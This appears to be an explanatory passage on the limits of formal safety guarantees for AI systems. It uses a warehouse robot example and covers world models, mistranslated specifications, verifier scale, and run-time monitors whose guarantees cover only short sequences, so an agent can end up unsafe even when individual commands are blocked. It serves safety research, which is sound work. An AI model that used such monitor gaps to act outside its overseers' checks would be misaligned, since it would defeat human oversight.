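$$P_M(\text{serious injury in an hour of operation}) \ \le\ 10^{-7} \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of world models that covers wet and dry floors and the different ways people might move. The result would have the same unit as the tolerable risk, and the assessor could compare the two directly.

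The obvious objection is that nobody has such a world model. It would have to include the floor, the scanner's blind spots and, for the handset assistant, how pickers act on its messages. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and says that they "remain challenging to construct". Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can overestimate danger and cover only a narrow setting, and the system can switch to a simple fallback when observations no longer fit the model.

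*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simplified version that can be formally analysed. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplification. However, if the model's probabilities are off by up to $\eta$ at each decision, the errors can add up to $1800\,\eta$ over a mission of 1,800 decisions. Staying within the fleet's limit of 0.000005 per encounter therefore requires an $\eta$ of no more than about 3 in a billion, even if the robot is otherwise perfect. A carefully chosen conservative model could avoid some of this accumulation, but it would be very hard to show that a model learned from ordinary warehouse data is this accurate.

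Stating the harm formally is also difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formal methods for agents based on language models, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. "Keep clear of people" might become "stay half a metre from every detected person", which leaves out anyone the scanner misses. People can define and count physical injuries in a warehouse, but they may not agree on what to count as harm from a model that answers questions about law, medicine and politics.

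Current language models are also too large for verifiers, which can handle only much smaller networks. One way round this is to verify what the model produces. The Singapore Consensus describes extracting a learned skill as ordinary code and proving the code correct. This suits knowledge that people can write down, such as how to steer a rocket, but not how to recognise one's mother in a photograph. The warehouse could use this method for dispatch rules but would still need another solution for detecting people.

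According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, no current method is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with useful work. Run-time monitoring is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. The survey also cites a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. In the warehouse, an agent might move ten robots out of their bays and then order them through a crowded aisle. A monitor could correctly reject the second command but leave the robots blocking the fire exit, unless it also considers where they are waiting.
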